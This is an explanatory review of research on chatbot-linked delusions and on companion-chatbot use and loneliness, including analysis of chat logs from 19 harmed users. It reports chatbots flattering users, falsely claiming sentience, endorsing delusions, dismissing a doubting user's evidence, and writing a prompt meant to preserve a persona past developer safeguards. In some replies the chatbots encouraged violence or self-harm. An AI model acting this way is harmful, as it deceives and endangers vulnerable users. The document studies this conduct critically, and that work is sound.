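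Sceptics and their opponents disagree mostly about cases in which the chatbot is the catalyst. Torous calls these the truest form of AI psychosis, and says the catalyst role is very hard to prove, especially from media reports. Brooks is a weak example because his transcript shows signs of mania and he used cannabis. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, divide the cases differently. For instance, they separate a primary psychotic illness with AI themes from a mood disorder with AI themes. They conclude that existing reports are not enough to distinguish their categories reliably.

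### Rival explanations and how to test them

If researchers found that people who talk to chatbots for hours a day have delusions more often than other people, there would be at least five possible explanations, and more than one could apply to the same patient.

If chatbots cause delusions, healthy people who start using them heavily should develop delusions more often than similar people who don't, and the risk should be greater with more sycophantic models. It would be unethical to assign volunteers to a chatbot to try to make them deluded, but companies sometimes change a model for millions of users at once, for reasons unrelated to any one user's health. If GPT-4o was making people ill, new cases among its former users should have become rarer after OpenAI retired it in February 2026, unless those users moved to a similar model. A fall in new cases would not show whether the model was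 a catalyst or an amplifier, so researchers would also need to know who had symptoms beforehand.

Early illness could also cause the heavy use. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of mania and do not cause it. Sarma suggests in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that long chatbot sessions may be the same kind of sign. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode of psychosis often look up their delusional perceptions on the internet early on. A chatbot can now take the place of the search engine.

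Researchers can test this view by dating both the symptoms and the chatbot use. If the illness comes first, a patient's sleep, mood or suspicions should change before they start chatting more. Sarma's group is asking patients for their chat logs to compare with medical records, which should help. Even so, the start of a psychosis is hard to date. Tong and colleagues cite research in which anxiety, low mood and irritability usually came two to four weeks before the first delusions or hallucinations, and few patients could later say which day they became irritable.

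*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a case in which the order of events is hard to interpret. A 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history began asking a chatbot about her marriage roughly a year before she became a patient. Over several months, occasional use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. The replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from her husband that she became convinced he was secretly writing them. Her chatbot use clearly began before the delusion, but she already had an unhappy marriage, a toddler with recurrent infections and pressure to return to a demanding job, and by the end she was badly short of sleep. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, more sleep, less chatbot use and psychotherapy. Because these changed together, her recovery does not show which of them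 mattered.

Sleep loss, stimulants, cannabis, isolation or emerging mania could cause both the long conversations and the delusion. Mania is the most convincing candidate because it could explain the grandiosity, the sleeplessness and the long sessions without any contribution from the chatbot.

To test for a shared cause, researchers could compare heavy and light chatbot users who have similar sleep, drug use and mood. If the heavy users are no more likely to have delusions, the shared cause explains the link between heavy use and delusions. Researchers would have to measure sleep before the heavy use began, since chatbot use may itself cause later sleep loss. They could also study people who had manic episodes before chatbots existed. If these people's later episodes involving a chatbot don't last longer, occur more often or pose more danger than the earlier ones, the chatbot has probably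 added little.

Even when there is a shared cause, the chatbot may also contribute. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drugs had triggered his mania. The chatbot's replies then contradicted medical advice and appeared to reinforce his delusions.

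The chatbot may instead change only what the delusion is about, as the history of the air loom would suggest. In that case, delusions about AI should become more common while the total number of people with delusions stays the same. Patients with AI themes should be no sicker than others and recover no more slowly. Some people who have never used a chatbot should also develop delusions about one, as happened with the internet. Torous gives the example of someone developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The schizophrenia would probably continue to develop if the chatbot were taken away.

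With transcripts, researchers can also check whether the user or the chatbot first brought up the secret mission or the surveillance, a test that nobody could apply to the air loom. If users nearly always arrive with the whole story and the chatbot merely repeats it, the theme-only explanation is more plausible. Stein-Erik Soelberg's receipt is a counterexample, because ChatGPT supplied the hidden messages that he had only suspected.

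Finally, the pattern may come from how the cases were collected. Dramatic stories reach journalists and medical journals, while Au Yeung and colleagues note the lack of figures for the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. Suppose nine in ten of the people in harmful cases had talked with a chatbot about a cosmic mission. That would be alarming if only one in a hundred unharmed heavy users had done the same, but uninformative if nine in ten had. Finding out would require a sample of heavy users recruited without regard to whether they had been harmed.

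This problem limits a finding that seems to count against the sceptics. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 reports of harm, of which only 32.4% mentioned a previous mental illness and 5.9% a previous psychosis. The sceptics would expect higher figures. But these people were in the study because they had reported harm, and those who did not mention an illness may still have had one, or been developing one without knowing it.

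### What is different about a machine that answers

Carlbring and Andersson concede to their opponents that a chatbot, unlike a book or film, converses and can go along with a delusion, which therapists learn not to do. They think this makes the problem more serious, even though the psychosis itself is not new.

Torous makes the same concession from his own practice. He can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, because television is a one-way medium, but he cannot say that about a chatbot, since "AI really does talk to you". The doctor can dispute only what produced the words and whether they deserve trust.

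Au Yeung and colleagues therefore distinguish delusions about technology, which are old, from delusions that a person builds together with a technology, which are arguably new. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, single out constant availability and continuous feedback that depends on what the user has just written. Matthews had to invent everything the air loom did, whereas Chail's companion wrote its own replies to him about his plan.

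Nielsen and Osler still worry that these conversations can cause what they call "existential drift", in which a user's sense of what is real gradually moves away from other people's. Someone who loses touch with friends would normally notice that no one else shared an idea of theirs. A chatbot can make them feel that someone else shares their world, although it has no view of its own. Existential drift need not involve psychosis or even a false belief. It is a philosophical proposal, not yet supported by any measurements.

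The more practical objection is that making an existing illness worse is also a harm. Cigarette smoke is still harmful when it brings on an attack in someone who already has asthma. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in a person with no underlying vulnerability, but he allows that it might make an episode worse or bring it on sooner. That could mean a longer stay in hospital, or a first breakdown during university instead of years later.

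The sceptical argument is also weak when it assumes that a vulnerable person would have become ill anyway. Many people with a family history of schizophrenia never develop it. If weeks of sleepless conversation trigger psychosis in one of them, the conversations are a cause alongside the inherited risk, and unlike that risk, somebody could have changed them.

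## The view that attachment and heavy use are mostly harmless or helpful

Unlike the previous two views, the third starts from ordinary users rather than people who became ill. Masahiro Yamada, a family sociologist at Chuo University, surveyed 8,200 Japanese people aged 20 to 59. About one in six of those who had used AI for personal purposes had at times thought they were in love with it, according to Asia Business Daily's *My Ideal Type Who Says What I Want to Hear*. Because such feelings are this common, they cannot usually end as Jonathan Gavalas's did.

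People who hold this view accept that some users come to harm. They doubt that the risk comes from romance, companionship or long hours of use, and they think many users are better off with a chatbot than without one.

### What users say they gain

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts in a Reddit forum about relationships with chatbots, which had more than 27,000 members. One member announced an engagement, with a ring, to a chatbot called Kasper. Members had often started using chatbots for practical tasks, not to find a partner. They said they felt less lonely and mentally healthier, and had support at any hour. Of the posts, 71.0% mentioned no harm, 9.5% mentioned emotional dependence and 4.6% mentioned confusion about what was real.

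Those percentages probably make the relationships look better than they are. The forum restricts who can take part and is meant to be supportive, and the team could collect only its most popular posts. An AI model classified the posts, and its classifications agreed only moderately with a second model's. People can also be harmed without posting about it.

The forum is better evidence of what members believe. Its moderators ban debate about whether AI is conscious because it tends to derail discussion, so a member can wear Kasper's ring without claiming that Kasper has feelings. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 British and American adults who used chatbots socially into five profiles, from people who treated the chatbot mainly as a tool to people with an intimate bond. They found that users could have deep companionship with a chatbot without attributing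 a mind to it. Interviewees in Loughborough University's *AI in everyday life* were also clear that they were talking to a machine, although many described an emotional connection.

Affection for a chatbot does not require a false belief, as a delusion does. According to the lawsuit, Gavalas believed that Gemini was conscious. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's tender messages while knowing that a program produces them has not made that mistake.

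What the user would have without the chatbot also matters. According to earlier research summarised in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), people turn to AI partners mainly because they are isolated, lack support or are unhappy with their human relationships, and confiding freely brings some of them relief. Without the chatbot, they may have nobody to talk to. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, though in another study daily texting with a human peer worked better. It also cites a 2024 study of students who used the companion app Replika, once the best-known evidence of benefit, in which 3% credited the app with helping to prevent their suicide. That figure rests on users' own accounts of an older chatbot and is now mostly of historical interest.

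### Two surveys that compare users with non-users

Forum posts provide no comparison with people who don't use a chatbot. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Of these, 168 had used a chatbot in the previous three months for company, reassurance or to share their feelings and experiences. Everyone answered three questions about loneliness, such as how often they felt left out, which gave a total score from 3 to 9.

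The users averaged 5.01 and the others 5.87. This is surprising because the users had fewer relatives and friends to turn to, which normally goes with more loneliness. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for education, income, health, recent bereavement and other circumstances, the gap was about 1.2 points for someone with average human contact and wider for people with less.

| Human contact score (0–30) | Predicted loneliness, non-users | Predicted loneliness, users | Difference |
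|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |

One explanation is that a chatbot matters most to people who have few others to talk to. But in the results, a user with a contact score of 12 is less lonely than a non-user with a score of 20, even though 36% of the users talked to the chatbot less than once a week. An occasional chat seems unlikely to do more for a 70-year-old than a wider circle of family and friends. Users were also better educated and more confident with smartphones. The team adjusted for both, but had no information about how lonely people were before they started using chatbots, or why some of them started.

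Among the 168 users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot were lonelier. Chen and colleagues measured dependence by asking how far users agreed with four statements, for example that they felt unsettled when the chatbot was unavailable and that they found it difficult to stop. Each extra point on this five-point scale went with 0.75 more points of loneliness, after adjustment for human contact and frequency of use. Very roughly, since the two results come from separate calculations, a user about 1.6 points more dependent than average would be as lonely as a similar non-user. Frequency of use had no clear relationship with loneliness, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

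The dependence result does not show that dependence makes people lonely, since people who are already lonely may be more likely to come to need a chatbot. It does suggest that how often someone talks to a chatbot is a poor measure of whether they can manage without it.

In the much larger Japanese survey, Atsushi Nakagomi and colleagues analysed answers from 14,721 adults across the country. Their university, Chiba University, describes the results in a press release, *対話型「AIコンパニオン」の利用が主観的ウェルビーイングを高める可能性* (2026). People who used companion apps such as Replika or Character.AI rated their life satisfaction, happiness and sense of purpose slightly higher than people who used no AI, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points on scales from 0 to 10. People who used AI for tasks such as searching and summarising showed no clear difference from non-users, so general enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't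 fully explain the companion users' higher ratings.

The link with well-being was strongest among the loneliest people. It was also stronger among those with a moderate level of contact with friends than among those with very little or a great deal, while family ties made little difference. These subgroup comparisons are shaky because only 291 people, about 2% of the sample, used a companion app. The team also counted people as companion users only if they used such an app, so someone who confided in ChatGPT every night did not qualify. Nor would Gavalas, Micky Small or Allan Brooks, who all used general-purpose chatbots.

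Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) seems to conflict with these findings. It reports that among Character.AI users in the United States, those with few offline ties who sought emotional support from chatbots had lower well-being. The results may differ partly because the Stanford researchers compared users of one app with each other, whereas the Chinese and Japanese teams compared users with non-users. A lonely user could be worse off than other users and still better off than an equally lonely person who doesn't use a chatbot.

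### Why frequent use is not in itself an illness

By 2025 researchers had developed at least four questionnaires to measure "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for drug addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, think this was premature. They argue that before calling a behaviour addictive, researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, meaning the person no longer manages work, study or relationships. They found that existing chatbot studies did not provide this evidence.

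A translator who works with a chatbot for eight hours a day might think about it on the train and be irritable when it goes down, as a carpenter would be without a saw. If she can stop at six, sleeps well and sees her friends, there is nothing to treat, even though a questionnaire designed for drug users might count her as preoccupied and in withdrawal. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues warn that labelling such use "addiction" would lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation, and they see the label as part of a long history of moral panics about new technology. Other specialists in online addiction also discuss the term critically in *The role of artificial intelligence in general*.

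Some later findings support them. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' own reports of dependence did not match time-based measures or existing dependence scales. One scale item, "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot", describes an experience that people also have when reading a good novel. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. The factors that mattered included a small social network, problematic use and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood).

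Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon*, reply that researchers should avoid both treating everyday behaviour as illness and leaving real problems undiagnosed. When Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues published their critique in early 2025, few people had looked for the evidence they wanted. Shen's team has since collected accounts from users whose chatbot use interfered with their daily lives, according to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* Chad Nicholls, whose work on a therapy chatbot took him away from his family, would probably meet the test of functional impairment.

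A more serious gap is that users have to notice distress and loss of control themselves, and a person with a grandiose belief may notice neither. Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, and someone who thinks he has made a momentous discovery may not want to stop. The argument that heavy use alone is not an addiction seems right, but it offers little reassurance about delusions.

### Who answers the surveys, and when

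Both the Guangzhou and Japanese surveys are cross-sectional (researchers measured everything at one time), so they cannot show whether the chatbot made people less lonely or whether people who were coping well took to it more readily. The Guangzhou survey also counted people as non-users if they had tried a chatbot for company, disliked it and stopped more than three months earlier. If unhappy users tend to leave, the remaining users will look happier than the non-users even if the chatbot helped nobody.

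Satisfied users are also easier to find. For *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) recruited 666 Chinese adults through online communities for AI companions. People presumably leave these communities when they lose interest. People in psychiatric wards are also unlikely to fill in online questionnaires.

Rare harm would be very hard to detect in such surveys even with perfect recruitment. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots caused delusions in one companion user in a thousand. A random sample of 291 users would have about a 75% chance of including none of the affected users, and even if it included one, that person's low score would barely change the average. The Japanese result is therefore compatible with a danger that would affect thousands of people among millions of users.

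Chatbots that comfort users in the short term may also harm them later. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes experiments in which brief chats with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness. However, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) covers a 12-month study that suggests using chatbots for company may add to loneliness over time. Experiments covered in PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* found both psychological benefits and less desire for offline relationships. Sahandi and Banks's findings may help explain how both can happen. In their sample, users with closer bonds felt much more cared for in their relationship with the chatbot, but closeness was only weakly associated with loneliness in general.

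The comfort a chatbot provides may itself encourage dependence. Liu, Shih and colleagues found that users whose chatbot better satisfied their needs for connection, competence and free choice also scored higher on problematic dependence. This link may partly reflect the wording of the dependence questions, since one was about feeling understood, which is also close to describing a satisfying conversation. Even so, people could plausibly find the chatbot that helped them most the hardest to give up. In *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky (2026) conclude from preliminary findings that AI may do the most good when it supports human relationships rather than replacing them.

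### How all three views could be true

The three views conflict much less if they describe different people. For all three to hold, most users who love a chatbot or talk to it for hours must benefit a little or be unaffected. A few must already be falling ill, with their long conversations a symptom. For a few others, the chatbot's agreement must turn a doubtful idea into a conviction. Affection and long hours alone could not be enough to cause this, so something else, such as having nobody else to ask, must separate these users from contented ones.

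The same warm, agreeable replies would also have to help one person and mislead another. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, proposes that identical systems intensify the emotional states users already have, with good, neutral or bad results. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes likewise divided the companion users they studied into seven groups, including "Well-Adjusted Moderate", "Socially Challenged Frequent" and "Fulfilled Dependent". The last name suggests that some people rely heavily on a chatbot and are content.

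The least certain condition is that users stay in the same group. Brooks began with his son's homework, and a survey that week would have counted him as a satisfied user. If contented users often become dependent, or if months of comfort make a chatbot's strange claims easier to believe, the three views may describe stages one person goes through rather than separate groups of users. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to find out.

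## What the chat logs of 19 harmed users show

Chat logs record how one person's conversations changed over months, which a single survey cannot do. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and at least five logs span more than two years.

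Many of the 19 users came from the Human Line Project, and some had already appeared in widely read news stories. Several spent weeks caught up in their beliefs, which seriously harmed their careers and relationships. One died by suicide. Jared Moore, the study's first author, says in Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* that this person's conversation grew "dark and harmful".

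Everyone in the study had reported harm, so there is no comparison group. The logs can show what chatbots wrote to these users, but not whether chatbots wrote anything different to people who weren't harmed.

The amount of material also varies greatly between users. One person exchanged 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total, while five people submitted a single conversation each. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. To keep the heaviest users from dominating the results, the team calculated most percentages for each user separately and then averaged them.

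Most of the chatbot's messages came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which later replayed parts of these logs to newer models, put GPT-4o's share at 89.5% and GPT-5's at 10.5%. For eight of the 19 users, the model is unknown.

### How a language model labelled the messages

The team drew up 28 labels. Some apply to the user's messages, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others to the chatbot's, such as claiming to be sentient (able to feel or have experiences). The label for delusional thinking covers messages whose writer seems to believe something impossible or extremely implausible. It leaves out fiction, jokes and widely shared beliefs such as astrology and the common religions, much as psychiatrists don't count beliefs shared by a person's culture as delusions. Because the label applies to one message at a time, it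 cannot show whether a belief was fixed, as a delusion is.

There were too many messages for researchers to read each one 28 times, so a language model labelled them. The team gave the model each message with the three messages before it and the definition of one label, and the model scored from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted that label. The team counted a message as fitting if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some labels.

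To check the results, the researchers took 10 messages the model had flagged and 10 random ones for each label, 560 in all. Three people judged each message without seeing the model's answer. The model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.57 between the model and the majority and 0.61 among the people. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the difficulty of the task, since people also differ over whether a message expresses a sincere belief.

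The model's errors were mostly false positives. It missed 8 of the 191 messages that most raters thought deserved the label, but it flagged 116 that they rejected. Among the random messages alone, it flagged 49 and the raters flagged 25. The study's percentages are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Some are also much less reliable than others.

| What the message does | Average share of that speaker's messages | Flagged messages that raters confirmed |
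|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims or implies it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusional idea | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusional idea | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot overstates its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot restates the user's point | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |

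The last column is only a rough guide because so few messages were checked for each label. The figures for sentience and romance look fairly reliable, but the figure for grand significance could be several times too high.

### Praise and grand significance

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in at least one way. The chatbots often restated what a user had written, extended it, and then told the user that the result was unique and important. When one user remarked that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot replied that this was "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Another chatbot described a user's idea as the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

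The loop theory depends on replies like these, which also gave users a reason to feel chosen. Even if only about a third of the grand-significance labels were correct, more than one in ten chatbot messages would have described the user or their ideas as having historic, cosmic or spiritual importance.

It is less clear whether the flattery was unusual for a chatbot. The team's definition of sycophancy is broad enough to include ordinary encouragement such as "You're on the right track", which a chatbot might also write to someone learning to bake bread. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models in general. That estimate measured something different, but the two figures give no strong reason to think that harmed users received much more flattery than everyone else. If they didn't, something about the topic, the length of the conversation or the person must explain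 why the flattery did more damage.

The chatbots also endorsed delusional ideas in a larger share of their messages than the users did, 29.4% against 15.5%. Chatbot messages tend to be much longer, which leaves more room for a sentence that meets the definition, so the gap doesn't show that the chatbots were more deluded than the users, or deluded at all. The same study found signs of delusion in more than 45% of all messages, but that figure includes any message with mystical themes or talk of AI consciousness, so it is a poor measure of how often anyone held a false belief.

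### Discoveries, powers and a conscious chatbot

The researchers also summarised what had happened to each user. Most of the logs have more than one theme.

| Theme | Users (of 19) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New pseudoscientific theories | 9 | A user believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein |
| AI sentience | 9 | A user believed that the chatbot was being "tormented" |
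| Rituals | 6 | A user devised a special greeting to check the chatbot's identity |
| Supernatural powers | 4 | A user asked the chatbot to list the powers in their body |
| Being watched | 3 | A user who discussed science fiction came to believe that others were observing them |
| Romantic attachment | 3 | A user planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing |
| Telling the authorities | 2 | A user decided to notify space agencies of a way to see the future |

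Grandiose themes are far more common than persecutory ones in the chat logs, as they are in the cases from news reports. This agreement is only weak evidence that the pattern holds more widely, because a support group that became known through stories of false discoveries will attract more people with similar stories.

Unlike older cases of technology delusions, transcripts can show who brought the strange idea into the conversation, and the summaries suggest that this varied. The user who wanted to notify space agencies based their discovery on the chatbot's incorrect explanation of physics. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot responded with a new, named theory of physics that the two then developed together. But one user gave the chatbot long texts about AI consciousness and superintelligence, and another arrived with a form of mysticism they had created.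 The explanation that chatbots merely repeat what an ill person tells them therefore fits only some of these logs.

These conversations could also start with fiction, which lets a writer spend weeks on a premise without having to decide whether it is true. One user began by writing stories with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

All 19 users wrote at times as if the chatbot were sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was. One message read, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." From reading the logs, Moore and colleagues think the belief in sentience came before many of the users' other beliefs, since a user who thinks they have found a conscious superintelligence has a reason to trust what it says about physics. They did not test that order statistically.

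The finding about users is also weaker than it sounds, because the label includes questions such as "Why do you feel angry?", which someone might ask in play or out of habit. Raters confirmed only 7 of the 12 user messages they saw with this label. Logs also don't show how firmly people believed what they typed. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) therefore interviewed nine people about their experience of such spirals, which they said they had been through. Like the 19 users, these people already saw the experience as harmful, which may affect how they remember it.

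In one log, a user doubted the chatbot's false claims about its own emergence and brought it articles and the opinions of people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others had "worked very hard to suppress". This turned a grandiose idea into a persecutory one and gave the user a reason to distrust anyone who disagreed.

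Sixteen of the 19 users wrote at least five messages about feeling alone, misunderstood or cut off, which fits the theory that isolation keeps the loop going. The study does not report whether they felt this way before the spiral or because of it. Fifteen wrote at least five messages that mentioned a mental disorder they had or thought they had. This does not show that illness came first, because the label covers self-diagnosis and conditions such as ADHD, and the team had no medical records. The team therefore could not determine how many of the 19 were already prone to psychosis or mania.

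### Romance and the fear of losing "their" chatbot

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and all 19 expressed friendship or partnership. Romance was a main theme for only three. One of these three was writing a screenplay, grew attached to a character the chatbot played, and fell in love after the chatbot produced love letters.

When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the average across all the logs. The odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the average. These are ratios of odds, not probabilities, so if the average probability were 25%, odds 7.4 times as high would raise it to about 71%. Part of the difference comes from comparing people who had romances with people who didn't. Even so, a chatbot that returns a declaration of love and then claims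 to have feelings gives a lonely user evidence for a false belief about what it is.

Users were less likely to send delusional messages just after romantic ones, at about 0.4 times the usual odds. One reason may be the labelling rule, which did not count sexual role play as delusional unless the user explicitly endorsed a delusion. Another may be that the two kinds of message tended to come from different users. Moore and colleagues noticed that some users treated the chatbot as a friend or colleague with whom they discovered fantastic technologies, while others had romantic and erotic relationships with it. The result fits the view that affection for a chatbot and false beliefs about the world are separate, though the same person may have both.

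Many users feared losing the chatbot they had come to know. A chatbot may seem different in a new conversation because the model no longer has the earlier conversation to continue, and a developer can change or withdraw the model. Users therefore made up rituals and coded messages to carry over "their" chatbot's memory and to check that it was still the same chatbot.

One user, whose log consists largely of sexual role play, asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the developer's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one that described the persona as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted it into one conversation after another and kept refining it. The chatbot then claimed the message had caused "emergent behavior".

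Such a ritual is likely to work because a model given a description of a sensuous and holy being will probably continue in character. To a user who already thinks the chatbot is conscious, the persona's return looks like proof that she survived, but the persona would return in the same way if the chatbot were not conscious.

The fear of erasure could also lead users to turn against the people who make chatbots. To someone who believes a chatbot is a person, the company that deletes it is a killer. The user who took their own life had concluded that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die.

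### Why romantic messages go with long conversations

The team also tested which kinds of message go with longer conversations. For each message, it counted how many messages were still to come in the same conversation and fitted this equation:

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the message has the label, 0 if not) + b₂ × (fraction of the conversation already over)

Because the equation uses a logarithm, e (about 2.718) raised to the power b₁ equals the expected remaining length after a message with the label divided by the expected remaining length after one without it, at the same relative point in the conversation. This ratio was more than 2 for romantic messages, whether from the user or the chatbot. Conversations also tended to be longer when the chatbot claimed sentience, overstated its abilities or gave the user's ideas grand significance.

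Romantic messages turn up in long conversations, but the equation cannot establish that a romantic message keeps people talking for twice as long. It compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations, so it mostly compares the total lengths of those conversations. For example, if a romantic conversation has 1,000 messages and a conversation about tax has 100, the first has 500 messages left at its halfway point and the second has 50, whatever anyone has just written.

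Affection from the chatbot may keep people talking, but a long conversation may also give a romance time to develop, or wear down the safeguards that would have stopped the chatbot from declaring love in its first reply. A user who fears that a new conversation will erase their partner also has good reason to stay in the old one for months.

A few heavy users may also account for much of the pattern. The chatbots sent 45,086 romantic messages, more than a fifth of everything they wrote, but the average share per user was only 9.1%, so the people with the largest logs received far more of these messages than the rest. The equation has no term for differences between people, so the ratio would rise if one very attached person also preferred long conversations. The team widened its margins of error to allow for the similarity between messages from the same user, but the ratio itself still includes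 any effect of differences between users.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could run in either direction, but they still recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop expressing romantic or platonic attachment and stop claiming to be sentient. Ending claims of sentience seems right whatever the regression shows, because they mislead the user about what the chatbot is. The case against expressing affection depends much more on the direction of causation, since many people outside this sample report that an affectionate chatbot comforts them.

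### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every message the model flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The team then looked at what the chatbot wrote within the next three messages.

| Chatbot's reply | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
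| Acknowledged the feelings behind the message | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The figure for discouraging suicide includes referrals to outside help, such as a crisis line. Acknowledging someone's pain can also be good practice, as it is for therapists, but a chatbot that does only that leaves out what might keep the person safe. In more than four cases in ten, these chatbots neither discouraged self-harm nor pointed to help within three messages.

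The chatbots handled violence even worse. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and said that if he still wanted to burn them after that, he should do it "with her beside you".

The percentages are less reliable than they look because the researchers checked all of the users' messages by hand, but not the chatbots' replies. In the general check of labels, raters confirmed only 3 of 10 messages that the model had flagged as encouraging violence, 3 of 10 flagged as encouraging self-harm, and 3 of 10 flagged as discouraging violence. Both the 33.3% for encouraging violence and the 16.7% for discouraging it may therefore be too high. The encouragement figure may be off by less than this check suggests, because replies to an openly violent message are more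 likely to deserve the label than flagged messages in general.

The messages also came from few people. Only three users wrote five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more of the violent ones. Moore called these conversations "edge cases" among the 19, according to Futurism. The rates reflect how chatbots responded to a handful of people in crisis, and should not be applied to the millions of other users. They do show that a widely used chatbot sometimes encouraged a user's violent thoughts, and one such reply could get someone killed.

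### A model of who leads whom

These counts don't establish whether the chatbots changed what users believed. Each user might have developed the same beliefs anyway, with the chatbot only following the user's lead. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested whether a delusional message from one side makes a delusional message from the other side more likely later on. They used the same method of labelling delusional messages on the logs of 19 users, which contained about 390,000 messages.

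Their model has four paths of influence:

- Chatbot to user: the user picks up or grows bolder about an idea that the chatbot has endorsed.
- User to chatbot: the chatbot mirrors an idea that the user has endorsed.
- User to user: having endorsed an idea once, the user keeps returning to it.
- Chatbot to chatbot: the chatbot stays consistent with what it has already written.

Each path has a running total of influence. A delusional message adds to the total, which then fades as the conversation moves on. The rule is:

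influence now = e^(−λ) × (influence at the last turn + new delusional messages)

A turn here means a message from the person or chatbot on the receiving end. The constant λ sets how fast the influence fades, and each path has its own. The running totals then feed into the chance that the next message is delusional. For the user's messages:

log-odds = baseline + β₁ × (influence from the chatbot) + β₂ × (influence from the user's own messages)

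Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. The researchers chose the values of λ and β that best fitted the logs, and let the β values and baselines differ from person to person.

For a typical user in the study, the baseline log-odds that any given message is delusional are −2.98, or a chance of about 5%. The coefficient for the chatbot's influence is 1.25, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5 and raises the chance to about 15%.

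A single delusional message from the chatbot has a smaller effect than this, because under the timing rule its influence fades once before the user replies. On this path e^(−λ) is 0.42, so one message adds 1.25 × 0.42, or 0.53, and raises the user's chance from 5% to about 8%. When the two sides take turns, the chatbot's influence alone levels off below the full 1.25 even if every one of its messages is delusional, and the user's chance rises no higher than about 11%.

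The rest of the influence comes from the user's own earlier messages. If the user's last message and the chatbot's reply were both delusional, the chance that the next message will be is about 15.5%. If both sides have written only delusional messages for a long stretch, the chance is about 72%. In this model, each message has only a small effect, but these effects can add up to a large one if new messages arrive before the earlier effects have faded.

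### How long each influence lasts

The half-life of a path is the number of turns it takes for half of an influence to fade.

| Path | Coefficient | Half-life (turns) | Log-odds added by one message at the next turn | Average influence across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
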